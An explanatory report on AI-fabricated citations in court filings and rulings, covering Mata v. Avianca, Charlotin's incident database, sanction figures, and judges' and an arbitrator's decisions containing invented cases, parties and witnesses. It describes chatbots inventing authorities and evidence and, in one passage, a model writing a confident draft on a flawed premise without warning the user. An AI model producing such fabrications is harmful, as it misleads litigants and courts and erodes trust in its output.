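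Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. According to *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge Castel searched for them himself, failed to find them, and ordered Mata's lawyers to file copies. LoDuca got more time by saying he was on vacation, though it was Schwartz who was away. They then filed excerpts from the invented opinions. One of these, *Varghese*, began as a claim over a man's death and turned into a complaint by a passenger denied boarding on an overbooked flight. Schwartz had already looked for the full opinion and found nothing, but he testified that he never imagined ChatGPT could make a case up.

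The lawyers did not start to admit the truth until 25 May, more than two months after Avianca's warning. Castel wrote that things would have looked quite different if they had done so earlier. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but found that both men had acted in bad faith. They and their firm had to pay $5,000 and write to every judge ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion, according to the ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*.

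LoDuca did much the same as the Harris County judges who signed prosecutors' findings apparently without reading them. He trusted a colleague of more than 25 years and signed what the colleague had written.

### Charlotin's database

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher who teaches legal data analysis, began collecting such cases in April 2025 to find out whether they were a real problem. His public list had 116 entries on 25 May 2025, when Willison (2025) linked to it in *AI Hallucination Cases*. It had 719 in mid-December, according to Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026), and 1,352 in late April 2026, according to Charlotin's own page. On 10 October the total was 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States. The latest count is 2,334, from Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, published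 on 23 November.

Charlotin lists court decisions, not filings, and includes one if the court discussed AI in more than a passing reference and found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. He also includes a few in which someone alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it. Many of the decisions impose no penalty. Of the 50 that his page listed for 9 to 23 January 2026, 21 ended in a warning and only five in a fine or an order to pay costs. In one decision, a California judge refused to sanction a lawyer who had taken a nonexistent Wisconsin case from Bloomberg Law's research service, because the mistake was neither reckless nor in bad faith.

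Charlotin can't list errors that nobody caught, or that a judge noticed and ignored. In one Kansas case, the court did not establish whether a man without a lawyer had cited invented material. Charlotin ran the brief through a citation checker that he developed and offers to lawyers, and it flagged at least two items as invented. State courts are probably the largest gap. They handle the vast majority of American cases (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*), but in June 2026 his American entries came from about 340 state cases and 720 federal ones, according to the UNC Law Library. He depends partly on referrals and searches, and finds American decisions easier to obtain than those of most other countries. A separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

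### Why the numbers rose, and why they may be falling

Vaquill, a legal data company, counted the American entries involving lawyers in Charlotin's file. There were 4 for 2023, 14 for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to 12 October. Worse software cannot explain the rise, since Liu and colleagues found that early versions of ChatGPT invented a far larger share of their citations than later versions did.

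Greater use of AI probably explains some of the increase. Hicks cites a Law360 survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates, who are mostly law students, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Detection probably also improved. In early 2023, a judge who could not find a case might have suspected a typing error, but after *Mata* an invention was an obvious possibility. Reporting changed too, because nobody was compiling this list before April 2025, and a later search could easily have missed a 2023 decision that mentioned fake cases in a paragraph. Nobody has worked out how much each of these contributed, and nobody can calculate an error rate from the counts without knowing how many filings people write with AI.

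The trend seems to have reversed in 2026. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better AI tools. The fall is probably real but smaller than it looks, because he keeps adding older decisions. His total grew by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, but it included only 117 decisions from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were older. The third-quarter figure may still rise.

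The counts also provide little information about errors that are harder to see. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client did not need to give up, or relied on rulings that a court had since set aside. Such errors can occur even when every cited case is real, so invented cases could become less common while unsupported citations that courts never notice increase.

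Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. He is plainly right about the cases that courts have caught, which are few compared with the millions of lawsuits Americans file.

### Who files invented citations?

Most of the filers have no lawyer. Vaquill counted 885 American entries for people representing themselves, about 59% of the total, and 587 involving lawyers, about 39%. Many people who represent themselves cannot afford a lawyer, and a free chatbot is the nearest substitute. They also have difficulty checking its answers, since they may not know how to read a citation or have access to a commercial legal database.

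The best analysis of the lawyers is by the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (2025). She examined 114 American cases from June 2023 to early October 2025 and looked up the firm behind each filing:

| Firm size | Firms | Share of 129 |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50.4% |
| 2 to 25 lawyers | 51 | 39.5% |
| More than 25 lawyers | 11 | 8.5% |
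| Government | 2 | 1.6% |

The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%. Only 34 of the court orders identified the AI tool. Of those, 18 named some version of ChatGPT and another six involved Westlaw's AI products.

These figures do not show that a solo lawyer is more likely to make this mistake than a lawyer at a large firm. Small practices make up most of the American profession, as Pfefferkorn points out, so they would dominate the list even if all lawyers were equally careless. However, a large firm can have a junior lawyer check each citation, while a solo lawyer with a full caseload often has nobody to ask. Large firms still appear in her sample, including two with more than 1,000 lawyers.

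### What the penalties look like

Penalties are usually modest. Vaquill found a dollar figure for 158 of the 587 entries involving American lawyers, and the median was $3,000, including any legal fees the lawyer had to repay. In one of the milder cases, a federal judge in Maine ordered a lawyer to take a course on generative AI and set up clear procedures at her firm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026).

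The largest sum comes from *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon family's dispute over a winery. The plaintiffs' briefs contained 15 invented cases and eight invented quotations. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) reports that when the fakes came to light, the plaintiffs' lawyers gave no explanation and offered only to file a list of corrections if the other side sought sanctions. One of the clients may have generated some of the material. In December 2025 the judge struck the briefs, dismissed the plaintiffs' claims permanently and fined the lead lawyer $15,500. In March 2026 he set the fees owed to the defendants at $94,704 and made a local lawyer who had barely taken part responsible for 15% of them, according to Mealey's *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026). Most of the $110,000 total is therefore compensation. The judge called the case "a notorious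 outlier", according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*.

*Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, decided by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi in June 2026, is more unusual because both sides cited invented cases. A Louisiana lawyer was suing the city over legal fees. On each side, an out-of-state lawyer prepared the briefs with AI, and they were filed under the signature of a local lawyer who had not read them. Judge Sharion Aycock could not find six of the cited cases, four from the city and two from its opponent. Neither side had pointed out the other's invented cases, and all four lawyers said they first learned of the problem from her order.

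Aycock removed all four from the case and referred them to disciplinary authorities. She barred the two drafters from her district for two years, fined them $2,500 and $3,500, and fined the local lawyers $1,000 each. One drafter had argued that her statements of the law were correct even though the cases were fake. Aycock gave her no credit for this, calling it, in another judge's words, a "stroke of pure luck".

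AI can also invent evidence. In 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court held a lawyer in contempt over an AI-written brief that contained fabricated witnesses and testimony (KANW, 2026). He was appealing a client's murder conviction, and ChatGPT had made up police testimony, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. An invented witness is a more serious problem for an appeal court than an invented precedent, because a judge can look up a precedent in seconds but has to search a trial transcript to be sure that a witness never testified.

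Judges also punish what lawyers do after somebody finds the error, as the cases that NWSidebar and Vaquill describe illustrate:

| Case | Response once the problem surfaced | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock* (Oregon, 2025) | Promptly admitted two fake citations and took remedial steps | Court satisfied |
| *Fletcher v. Experian* (Fifth Circuit, 2026) | Was not forthcoming | $2,500 |
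| *Lnu v. Blanche* (Ninth Circuit, 2026) | Moved to correct the brief without disclosing AI use | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from that court |
| *People v. Crabill* (Colorado, 2023) | Falsely blamed an intern | Suspension for a year and a day, with 90 days served |

The cases differ in other ways, including the number of invented citations, so the table can't isolate the effect of evasion on the sanctions. But in both *Fletcher* and *Lnu* the judges wrote that candour would or might have led to a lighter sanction.

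### Do sanctions deter?

Two years after *Mata*, the programmer Simon Willison said he had been naive to assume that the publicity would warn off a lot of lawyers. The rise from 4 cases to 361 does not prove that sanctions failed, since there might have been many more without them, but it does show that one notorious example was not enough to deter lawyers.

Repeat offenders are stronger evidence against deterrence. One of the drafters in the Mississippi case apologised to Aycock at a hearing in January 2026, then in March filed two documents containing invented cases and statutes in a Louisiana bankruptcy court. According to Scientific American, an Alabama lawyer promised not to repeat his mistake and then cited nonexistent cases at the end of the next sentence. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers implicated in more than one case, one of whom judges called out four times in 30 days.

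Knowing the danger did not always prevent false citations either. The other Mississippi drafter was a partner in a firm whose written policy required lawyers to verify the software's output, and most of the training courses she took in 2025 had covered AI. Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025) reports that three lawyers at the firm Butler Snow signed off on a motion with false citations despite repeated internal warnings. The judge disqualified them, writing that the lapse showed "the need for more than a fine and reprimand."

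The evidence that sanctions deter invented citations is thinner. Cases fell during 2026 after a year of heavier penalties, which is consistent with deterrence, but better tools would also reduce cases. No database records the lawyers who now check every citation because they read about *Mata*. One sign of deterrence would be a faster fall among lawyers than among people representing themselves, who rarely follow legal news, but the published quarterly figures don't separate the two groups.

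Given the incentives, sanctions should have some effect on lawyers who know the risk. A busy solo practitioner could face a fine of a few thousand dollars, a disciplinary referral and a permanent place in a searchable list, while checking 20 citations might take an afternoon. Much depends on how likely the lawyer thinks they are to be caught. A penalty cannot influence someone who believes that the tool looks cases up, as Schwartz said he did in 2023. Judges no longer accept that excuse from lawyers, though it remains plausible for a tenant fighting an eviction without one.

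Sanctions for fake cases may also push lawyers towards errors that are harder to catch. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer whose opponents complained of invented quotations in an AI-revised brief. The next day, the lawyer filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks around the invented words but still misdescribed the cases. The judge in the Oregon winery case had treated a similar correction as a cover-up.

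Better data would help settle the question. *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026), in the newsletter Lawyer Ex Machina, describes a proposal by Oliver Roberts that courts report every AI-related sanction to the office that administers the federal judiciary. Researchers could then compare districts before and after their first severe penalty. They would still need to check every citation in a sample of unchallenged filings to learn how often invented ones go unnoticed.

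### Who bears the cost

Invented citations burden the opposing party first. Avianca's lawyers had to search for cases that did not exist and then explain to the judge why they could not find them. The fee award in the Oregon case is a rare indication of what this work costs, although it also covers the defendants' other work on summary judgment. Most opposing parties recover nothing, because most decisions impose no costs.

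Courts lose time they could spend on other cases. Aycock could not rule on the city's request for summary judgment because both sides' briefs were unreliable, so she held a hearing, cancelled a trial date and wrote a 23-page order on the lawyers' conduct. Her court had sanctioned lawyers in two similar cases six months earlier. The clients suffered too, because each had 60 days to find a new lawyer in a dispute already more than a year old.

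The most serious harm would be a wrong decision. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 California insurance dispute, the decision-maker was Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge appointed as special master to handle particular issues in the case. A lawyer for the plaintiff used AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at a second firm, K&L Gates, who built it into their brief. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist.

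Wilner wrote in his order, which ADR Services (2025) reprinted with Castel's, that the brief had "persuaded (or at least intrigued)" him. He looked up the cases it cited to learn more about them, and only then discovered that some did not exist. By his own account, the invented material had almost ended up in a judicial order. He caught it only because he was curious about the argument. He ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

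## How did false material get into courts' own decisions?

Wilner found the invented cases in the insurance dispute because he looked them up before he ruled. Other decision-makers did not check, and false material reached their signed decisions through a winning lawyer's draft in Georgia, a student intern's research in New Jersey and a law clerk's draft in Mississippi. It also appeared in an arbitrator's award in Québec.

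An invented citation in a decision shows that whoever signed it did not read the cited case, because the case does not exist. The Harris County files lacked this kind of evidence, and a judge who signs a prosecutor's findings word for word may have read them and agreed. An invented citation shows much less about who decided the result, and the courts that reviewed these decisions dealt with that uncertainty in different ways.

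### The winning lawyer's draft in Georgia

Nimat Shahid and Sufyan Esaam separated in July 2021, and she moved to Texas. He filed for divorce the next year and notified her by publishing a notice instead of having someone deliver the papers. A Georgia court granted the divorce in July 2022. In October 2023 she asked it to reopen the case, arguing that he had not made a reasonable effort to find her first. The court held a hearing and refused.

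The order refusing the wife's request relied on two cases that do not exist. According to Judge Watkins's opinion in *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, appears to have prepared the order. Lynch had already cited the same two cases in her written response to the wife's request, along with five others that the appeals judges also could not find. The false citations were therefore in the court's file before the judge signed the order, and a search for either case would have exposed them.

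The wife pointed out the two false cases when she asked for permission to appeal and again in her brief, but Lynch did not address the point. Of the 15 citations in Lynch's appeal brief, seven were to invented cases and four to real cases that had nothing to do with her argument. Lynch cited one of the invented cases to support a request that the wife pay Lynch's fees. The appeals judges thought this proportion of bad citations was consistent with a general-purpose chatbot, but they did not know whether Lynch had used one. They fined Lynch $2,500, the most their rules allowed, and made no finding on "who (or what)" had put the false cases into the order.

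The wife had not supplied a transcript of the hearing, and without one, Georgia's appeal courts normally presume that the trial judge followed the law. Watkins held that the two nonexistent cases rebutted that presumption. The court vacated, or cancelled, the order and told the trial judge to hold a new hearing. The divorce stayed in force in the meantime, and the appeals judges did not say whether the husband had searched hard enough for his wife.

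Under *Anderson*, appeals courts give a trial judge the usual deference even if the judge signed the winning side's draft. *Shahid* shows that, at least in Georgia, a judge can lose that deference if the draft cites an invented case. In Texas, misspelled names and next-day signatures did not have that effect.

In June 2026, in *Henry County Schools v. Grant*, the same Georgia court dealt with another such order. It found an AI-type error in the order, which the plaintiffs' lawyer had drafted, and called the situation "regrettable", as Berman (2026) reports in *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*. Berman also points to a litigant who forfeited a complaint about fictional cases in a ruling. Litigants can lose the right to raise such a complaint if they make it too late or in the wrong way.

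### An intern's research in New Jersey

On 30 June 2025, Judge Julien Neals issued an opinion in a lawsuit by investors against the drug company CorMedix. After Senator Charles Grassley asked him about the opinion, Neals (2025) wrote to the director of the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts that some of the research came from a law school intern who had used ChatGPT. By his account, the intern told nobody and broke the rules of both the law school and the chambers. Neals prohibited generative AI in research and drafting, but until then he had only told his staff this orally. He did not say who had turned the research into a draft.

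The errors were subtler than those in Georgia. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* lists quotations falsely attributed to the defendants, quotations missing from the decisions they supposedly came from, and wrong outcomes for cited cases. For those outcomes, the opinion said judges had denied motions to dismiss that they had granted. A motion to dismiss asks the judge to end a lawsuit at the start, so each wrong outcome made a precedent that favored the company appear to favor the investors. A clerk who checked only that each case existed would have missed all of these errors.

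According to Neals, nobody in chambers ran even that check. He wrote that his drafts normally go through several levels of review, including citation-checking software, but that someone docketed an early version of this opinion before that review. The company's lawyers wrote to him about the mistakes on 22 July, 22 days after the opinion appeared. He withdrew it the next day and removed it from public view.

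Neals wrote in a footnote to his final opinion that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion". The footnote does not mention ChatGPT. The public first learned about the use of AI from an anonymous source in the press, and Neals confirmed it only in his October letter. He blamed "human error", which fairly explains how the draft got out. He believed that review would have caught the false quotations, but the review never took place, so nobody can tell whether he was right.

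### A law clerk's draft in Mississippi

The best-documented case began with House Bill 1193, a 2025 Mississippi law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and universities. Teachers, professors, students, parents and organisations sued in June 2025, arguing that the law was too vague and violated their freedom of speech. On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate granted a temporary restraining order, an emergency order blocking the law until he could hear more from both sides.

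Wingate (2025) later wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public information from the docket. Perplexity looks up web pages before it answers, so the clerk was not relying on a chatbot's memory alone, as Schwartz had in *Mata*. The draft still contained a remarkable amount of fiction:

- Eleven of the plaintiffs had never been parties to the case. They included the Mississippi Library Association, the Black Student Union at Jackson State University and the Mississippi chapters of the Delta Sigma Theta sorority, according to Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*.
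- Two of the defendants were state officials whom nobody had sued in those roles.
- Four phrases in quotation marks, among them "critical race theory" and "institutional bias", appear nowhere in the law.
- Three universities had supposedly cancelled DEI programmes because of the law, but the record contained no evidence of this.
- Four people had supposedly given sworn statements. They do not appear in the record and may not exist.

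Catching these errors required comparing the draft with the complaint, the statute and the exhibits, as the Federal Judicial Center asks clerks to do. Looking up the cited cases would have caught almost none of them. Wingate gave nearly the same explanation as Neals. He said his chambers reviews every draft in several stages, but this one was docketed before the review. He called the cause "a lapse in human oversight".

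On 22 July the state's lawyers asked Wingate to clarify the order, and the plaintiffs' lawyers did not object. The next day he replaced it with a corrected version that kept the original date of 20 July, and the first version disappeared from the public docket.

The first order was corrected because it was unreliable, but the corrected version also cited an invented case. Vance and Bose (2025), reporters for the news site Mississippi Today and not parties to the lawsuit, wrote in *AI ruling?* on 28 July that it still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, supposedly a 1974 federal appeals decision, which they could not find.

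This weakens Wingate's explanation. If the only mistake had been posting an early draft instead of the reviewed final one, the replacement should have been free of false citations. Either the replacement had not gone through the chambers' review, or the review missed a nonexistent case, the easiest kind of false citation to catch. Wingate did not mention *Cousins* in his letter, although he wrote it nearly three months after the reporters asked him about the order.

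### "Clerical" mistakes

The state asked Wingate to put the first order back on the docket, marked as replaced, so that an appeals court could see everything he had issued. According to Mississippi Today, the state's lawyers argued that all parties were entitled to a complete and accurate record. Wingate refused on 1 August, calling the errors clerical. The ABA Journal quoted his response in its headline, *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*.

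Wingate gave a fuller account only after Grassley (2025), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to him in October. He explained that "clerical" meant that someone had failed to confirm certain information, and that the legal reasoning and the result were sound. He said he had taken the order down because people without lawyers might cite it. He added that the clerk of court kept a copy and that another was attached to one of the state's motions.

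Some of the errors fit that description. An extra plaintiff in the heading probably changed nothing. But the plaintiffs' main complaint was that the law was vague, and a judge weighing that complaint needs to know the law's exact wording. Closed university programmes would be evidence that the law was already doing harm, which a plaintiff must normally show to get an emergency order. These mistakes were about the substance of the case, even if Wingate would have ruled the same way without them.

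There is also reason to treat the two judges' letters as one source. The judges wrote them a day apart, and both used the sentence "It was a draft that should have never been docketed." Other passages match almost as closely, including the description of the chambers' review and the concern for litigants without lawyers. Presumably the judges worked from shared advice or a shared draft. Both accounts may be true, but neither confirms the other. In a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, one law professor said the excuses raised the question of whether judges regularly publish drafts.

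### The Fifth Circuit takes the case away

Wingate granted a preliminary injunction in August 2025, which blocked the law until a final ruling, and the state appealed to the federal Fifth Circuit. Ten days before the argument, the appeals court's clerk told the lawyers to be ready to discuss whether another judge should take over, according to Vance and Bose (2026), in *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban*. At the argument on 31 August 2026, Judge Jerry Smith asked the plaintiffs' lawyer, Rob McDuff, whether he thought the matter was serious. McDuff said it was, but added that "it's not as if AI told Judge Wingate" to grant the restraining order. Law360 reported in *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* that one of the judges also asked whether the panel could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed the decision.

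On 22 October the court vacated the injunction and ordered the chief judge of Wingate's district to reassign the case. Smith called the proceedings "a botch job, to say the least" and Wingate's orders "sloppy edicts based on falsehoods and fabrications". He also accused the trial court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", of manipulating the law, apparently to serve a policy agenda. Smith relied on Wingate's own explanation of how the errors arose. He added that the court was lucky the state had attached the first order to a motion, because Wingate had removed it from public view.

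The ruling is narrower than this language suggests. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) explains that only Judge Kurt Engelhardt joined the whole opinion. The third judge, Catharina Haynes, agreed only with the last paragraph, which vacated the injunction and reassigned the case. The court imposed no sanction and did not decide whether the law is constitutional, though it used ten pages to tell the next judge how to interpret the law.

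The first July order contained the false parties, quotations and statements, and its replacement still cited an invented case, but the order under appeal was the August injunction. The appeals judges also thought that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedents, so they might have ruled against the injunction even without the false material. Still, the ruling most affected the plaintiffs, who had neither written the false material nor opposed correcting it. Mississippi can now enforce the law against the teachers while the case continues, although they can ask the full Fifth Circuit to rehear the appeal.

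### An arbitrator's sources in Québec

In arbitration, the two sides choose a private decision-maker, whose ruling is called an award. Courts can set an award aside only on a few grounds, which do not include a mistake about the law. The Québec judge could not hear an appeal on the merits, so the judge had to explain exactly what was wrong with relying on an invented case.

The Centre de Santé Osman provides housing and care for adults under contract with Québec's public health system. It claimed about $1.2 million for a period when it had beds available but received no payment. Its contract required written notice of a dispute within 90 days, but the notice came almost three years after the health authority's final refusal to pay. The parties chose Michel Jeanniot as arbitrator. In August 2025, after a half-day hearing, he dismissed the claim as too late.

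Osman and its industry association asked a court to set aside an arbitration award, arguing that AI had written it. In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), the Quebec Superior Court examined the arbitrator's sources one at a time. Nobody could find an article that he had quoted and attributed to a legal scholar. Three court decisions he cited did not exist, and their reference numbers led to unrelated cases. The legal publisher SOQUIJ confirmed that a fifth source, an arbitration award that supposedly upheld a 30-day limit in a contract, did not exist either. A real decision with a similar number involved a 30-day limit set by Quebec's Labour Code, not by a contract.

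These five sources were the only authorities behind Jeanniot's reasoning. The other cases in the award appeared where he was summarising the parties' arguments.

The health authority replied that using AI is not a listed ground for setting an award aside, and that without an expert witness the court could not find that the arbitrator had used it. Justice Martin Sheehan agreed with the first point but thought it did not settle the matter. On the second, he held that the parties had to prove their case only on the balance of probabilities, and that the reference numbers that led elsewhere were enough to meet that standard. He did not identify a tool or say how much of the award it had written.

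Sheehan reasoned that people who choose an arbitrator are entitled to that person's own decision. Since writing reasons is part of deciding, he held, an arbitrator cannot hand it over to a third party, although clerks and research assistants may help as long as the arbitrator stays responsible for the text. He quoted an earlier Québec judgment's observation that decision-makers often discover that a first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it. Posner made much the same point about judges.

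Because every source was fictitious, Sheehan concluded that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and given up his role of checking the result. The invented sources were central to the award, so a party could reasonably believe that a proper search would have changed Jeanniot's mind. On 22 April 2026, Sheehan set the award aside and gave the parties 60 days to choose another arbitrator.

There is strong evidence that Jeanniot delegated the drafting, but weaker evidence that he delegated the decision. He had heard both sides, and the deadline in the contract was explicit. He might have decided himself that the claim was late and used AI only to find support. This is more plausible because Sheehan cited a real appeal judgment that upheld a 120-day notice period in a construction contract. The arbitrator may well have reached a defensible result while citing authorities that did not exist, much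 like the Mississippi drafter whose statements of law were a "stroke of pure luck".

*Cojocaru* suggests how far an invented citation can shift the burden. Justice Groves had copied most of his reasons from one side, and the Supreme Court of Canada still presumed that he had thought about them. Jeanniot got no similar benefit of the doubt with only five bad sources. The cases differ in that Groves could have read and accepted the family's argument, while no one could have weighed decisions that were never written. The courts were also applying different rules. Sheehan noted that an ordinary appeal court might uphold a ruling with the same fault if it found no error in the result. He also wrote that minor use of AI, or a false reference on a less important point, might not be enough to undo an award.

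### What the cases have in common

| Decision | Drafting and tool | False material | What failed | Who noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Shahid* order, Georgia | Apparently the winning lawyer, tool unknown | Two invented cases | Judge signed without looking them up | The losing wife | Appeal court ordered a new hearing |
| *CorMedix* opinion, New Jersey | Intern did research with ChatGPT | Invented quotations, reversed outcomes | Early draft issued before review | Company's lawyers | Judge withdrew it |
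| Restraining order, Mississippi | Law clerk used Perplexity | Parties, sworn statements, quotations, events | Early draft issued before review | State's lawyers | Judge replaced it |
| Replacement order, Mississippi | Not explained | One invented case | Not explained | Reporters | Appeal court cited it in removing the judge |
| *ARIHQ* award, Québec | Arbitrator, tool unknown | Five invented sources | Arbitrator did not check them | The losing parties | Court ordered a new arbitrator |

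In four of the five decisions, the side hurt by the ruling found the false material, and in the fifth, reporters did. Neither the people who signed the decisions nor their staff found it in time. This is partly how courts are meant to work, because losing lawyers read rulings closely and have reason to complain. But a party that finds a mistake after the ruling has already lost something, and it must pay to get the ruling corrected. In Québec, the award came out in August 2025, and the court sent the parties back to choose an arbitrator more than eight months later, in April 2026.

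The errors also differ in how quickly people found them. The state's lawyers took two days to see that the Mississippi order was wrong, because they knew who the opposing parties were and could read their own statute. The lawyers in *CorMedix* took about three weeks to find errors in what the decision said about real cases. Osman and its association filed their challenges just before the three-month deadline for contesting the award.

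No judge volunteered that AI was involved. Neals and Wingate explained themselves after a senator's inquiry, and in Georgia and Québec the judges could only infer AI use from the citations. That inference is usually sound, since clerks and lawyers rarely invented cases before 2023. But it can't show which tool produced a citation, what the drafter asked it to do or whether anyone changed the answer.

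### The decisions nobody has caught

These cases are a poor guide to how often courts issue false material, because each came to light through someone with the motive and means to check. The federal courts do not count such errors. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Grassley that it had heard of incidents involving AI in court filings but did not systematically track them nationally. That answer was about lawyers' filings, and the office gave no figure for judges' opinions. Charlotin's list, the closest thing to a count, also omits any ruling that nobody questioned.

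Outsiders can seldom investigate how errors got into a ruling. Christina Frohock, a law professor in Miami, pointed out to Vance and Bose in July 2025 that a judge can demand an explanation from a lawyer but a lawyer can't demand one from a judge. "We will probably never know what happened," she said, unless an appellate court insisted. Senator Grassley later asked for an explanation, and the Fifth Circuit used the answer he received. He wrote because the press had reported the errors, but most rulings get no press coverage.

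*Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, advises litigants to check every ruling against them for invented material, since that costs less than an appeal. This is sensible advice for a drug company or a state attorney general, but a tenant who loses an eviction case without a lawyer is much less able to check and may have only a few days to object. If the ruling cites a real case for a point that isn't in that case, even a tenant who looks it up could miss the error, and the landlord's lawyer, having won, has little reason to mention it.

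## Does an AI draft change the reasoning or only the wording?

Judge Wingate maintained that his restraining order reached the right result for sound reasons, even though his clerk's AI tool had put fabrications into the text. That defence works only if a judge can make a decision and then delegate the writing without affecting the decision. Justice Sheehan rejected that idea when he set aside the Québec award, because he regarded writing the reasons as part of deciding. Judges have argued about this for decades in relation to clerks. Several experiments now offer some evidence, though few involved judges.

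### When an opinion "won't write"

American judges say "it won't write" when a result collapses as they try to justify it. The federal appeals judge Patricia Wald explained in *The Rhetoric of Results and the Results of Rhetoric* (1995) that it is not so unusual for a judge to change the reasons, or even the result, midway through a draft. Beverley McLachlin, a former Chief Justice of Canada, recalls in her memoir that she usually began with a sense of the answer and that writing sometimes led her to a different one (quoted in *The Danger of AI in Decision Writing* on Slaw, a Canadian legal blog).

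A judge can reach a conclusion without noticing that two of the steps towards it conflict. In the overtime suit, the judge might accept on one issue that the supervisor ran the loading crew, and on another that she had no say over its schedule. The conflict is easier to see once both findings are on paper. Oldfather (2008), in *Writing, Cognition, and the Nature of the Judicial Function*, quotes Posner's explanation that reasoning which seemed sound "in the head" may look half-baked when written down, because writers step back and imagine how a reader would react.

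These recollections come from judges who value writing, and they do not show how often a draft changes a result. Wald also admitted that judges rarely follow the ideal. In virtually all cases, she wrote, the judge chooses the rhetoric to foreshadow the result. An appeals judge needs at least one colleague's vote and may give up a preferred argument to get it, so even an opinion that a judge wrote alone may leave out the reasoning that persuaded the judge.

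Writing can also make a decision worse. Oldfather reviews psychological research on "verbal overshadowing", in which people judge less well when they try to put a judgment into words. The danger seems greatest when a decision depends on many impressions that are hard to articulate. He concludes that writing usually improves a legal decision or leaves it unchanged, but may harm some decisions about complicated facts, and he warns that the experiments were far removed from courts. If he is right, a judge loses little by having someone else write up an easy ruling, but much more by handing over a difficult question about how two statutes fit together.

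### Can editing test a draft as well?

When a clerk writes the opinion, it is the clerk who discovers whether the reasoning works when written out. Oldfather points out that the writing then improves the clerk's analysis rather than the judge's. The clerk can still warn the judge of a problem, but a language model may give no such warning. Merlin gave Rodriguez ten impressive pages even though his request had assumed the answer. A judge could get some of that warning by asking the tool for the best draft on each side, but would then have to work out which one was right.

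*The horror isn't AI, it's what we're doing without it*, an opinion piece in the Daily Journal, defends AI drafting by arguing that American judges have reviewed, revised and signed other people's drafts for over a century and that no one has ever called this an abdication. The practice is old, but critics have come close to calling it an abdication. Oldfather cites Posner's remark that judges who delegate the writing avoid confronting the consequences of their decisions.

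Editing can also be a way of thinking. Allison Goddard, a California magistrate judge, told the ABA Journal that some of what the AI tool suggests is junk, but that evaluating it helps her think. A judge may also see a gap in someone else's argument sooner than one in their own. Editing should work well on faults visible in the text, such as contradictory findings or a rule stated too broadly.

Editing works less well on what a draft leaves out. In a lecture published by the Supreme Court of Victoria, Australia (2025), Chief Justice Richard Niall argued that summarising the evidence, finding the facts and writing the reasons are a single task. A summary that the judge did not prepare can shift the emphasis of the evidence or weaken whatever it omits. He acknowledged that judges already rely on chronologies and lists of issues, and that an AI summary can link to the source material. Oldfather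 called it an open question whether editing disciplines thought as much as writing does, though he suspected it does not.

According to Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026), Sir Colin Birss, a judge of the Court of Appeal in England, finishes a judgment himself and then asks the judiciary's secure chatbot to look for inconsistencies. This avoids the question of how an AI draft would affect his reasoning and keeps whatever discipline writing provides, but he still has to do the writing.

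Editing also depends on skills that judges acquired by writing. In *Avoiding the Third Rail of Legal AI* (2025), Artigliere, a retired judge, warns that lawyers and judges who let machines do too much of their thinking will lose the trial and error that builds judgment. Emilios Kyrou, a federal judge in Australia, raised the same concern, according to MLex's *Australian judge warns against AI use in decision-making* (2026). This is a prediction about what happens over a career, and AI drafting is too recent for anyone to have seen a judge's skills decline because of it.

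### Wikipedia and the Irish courts

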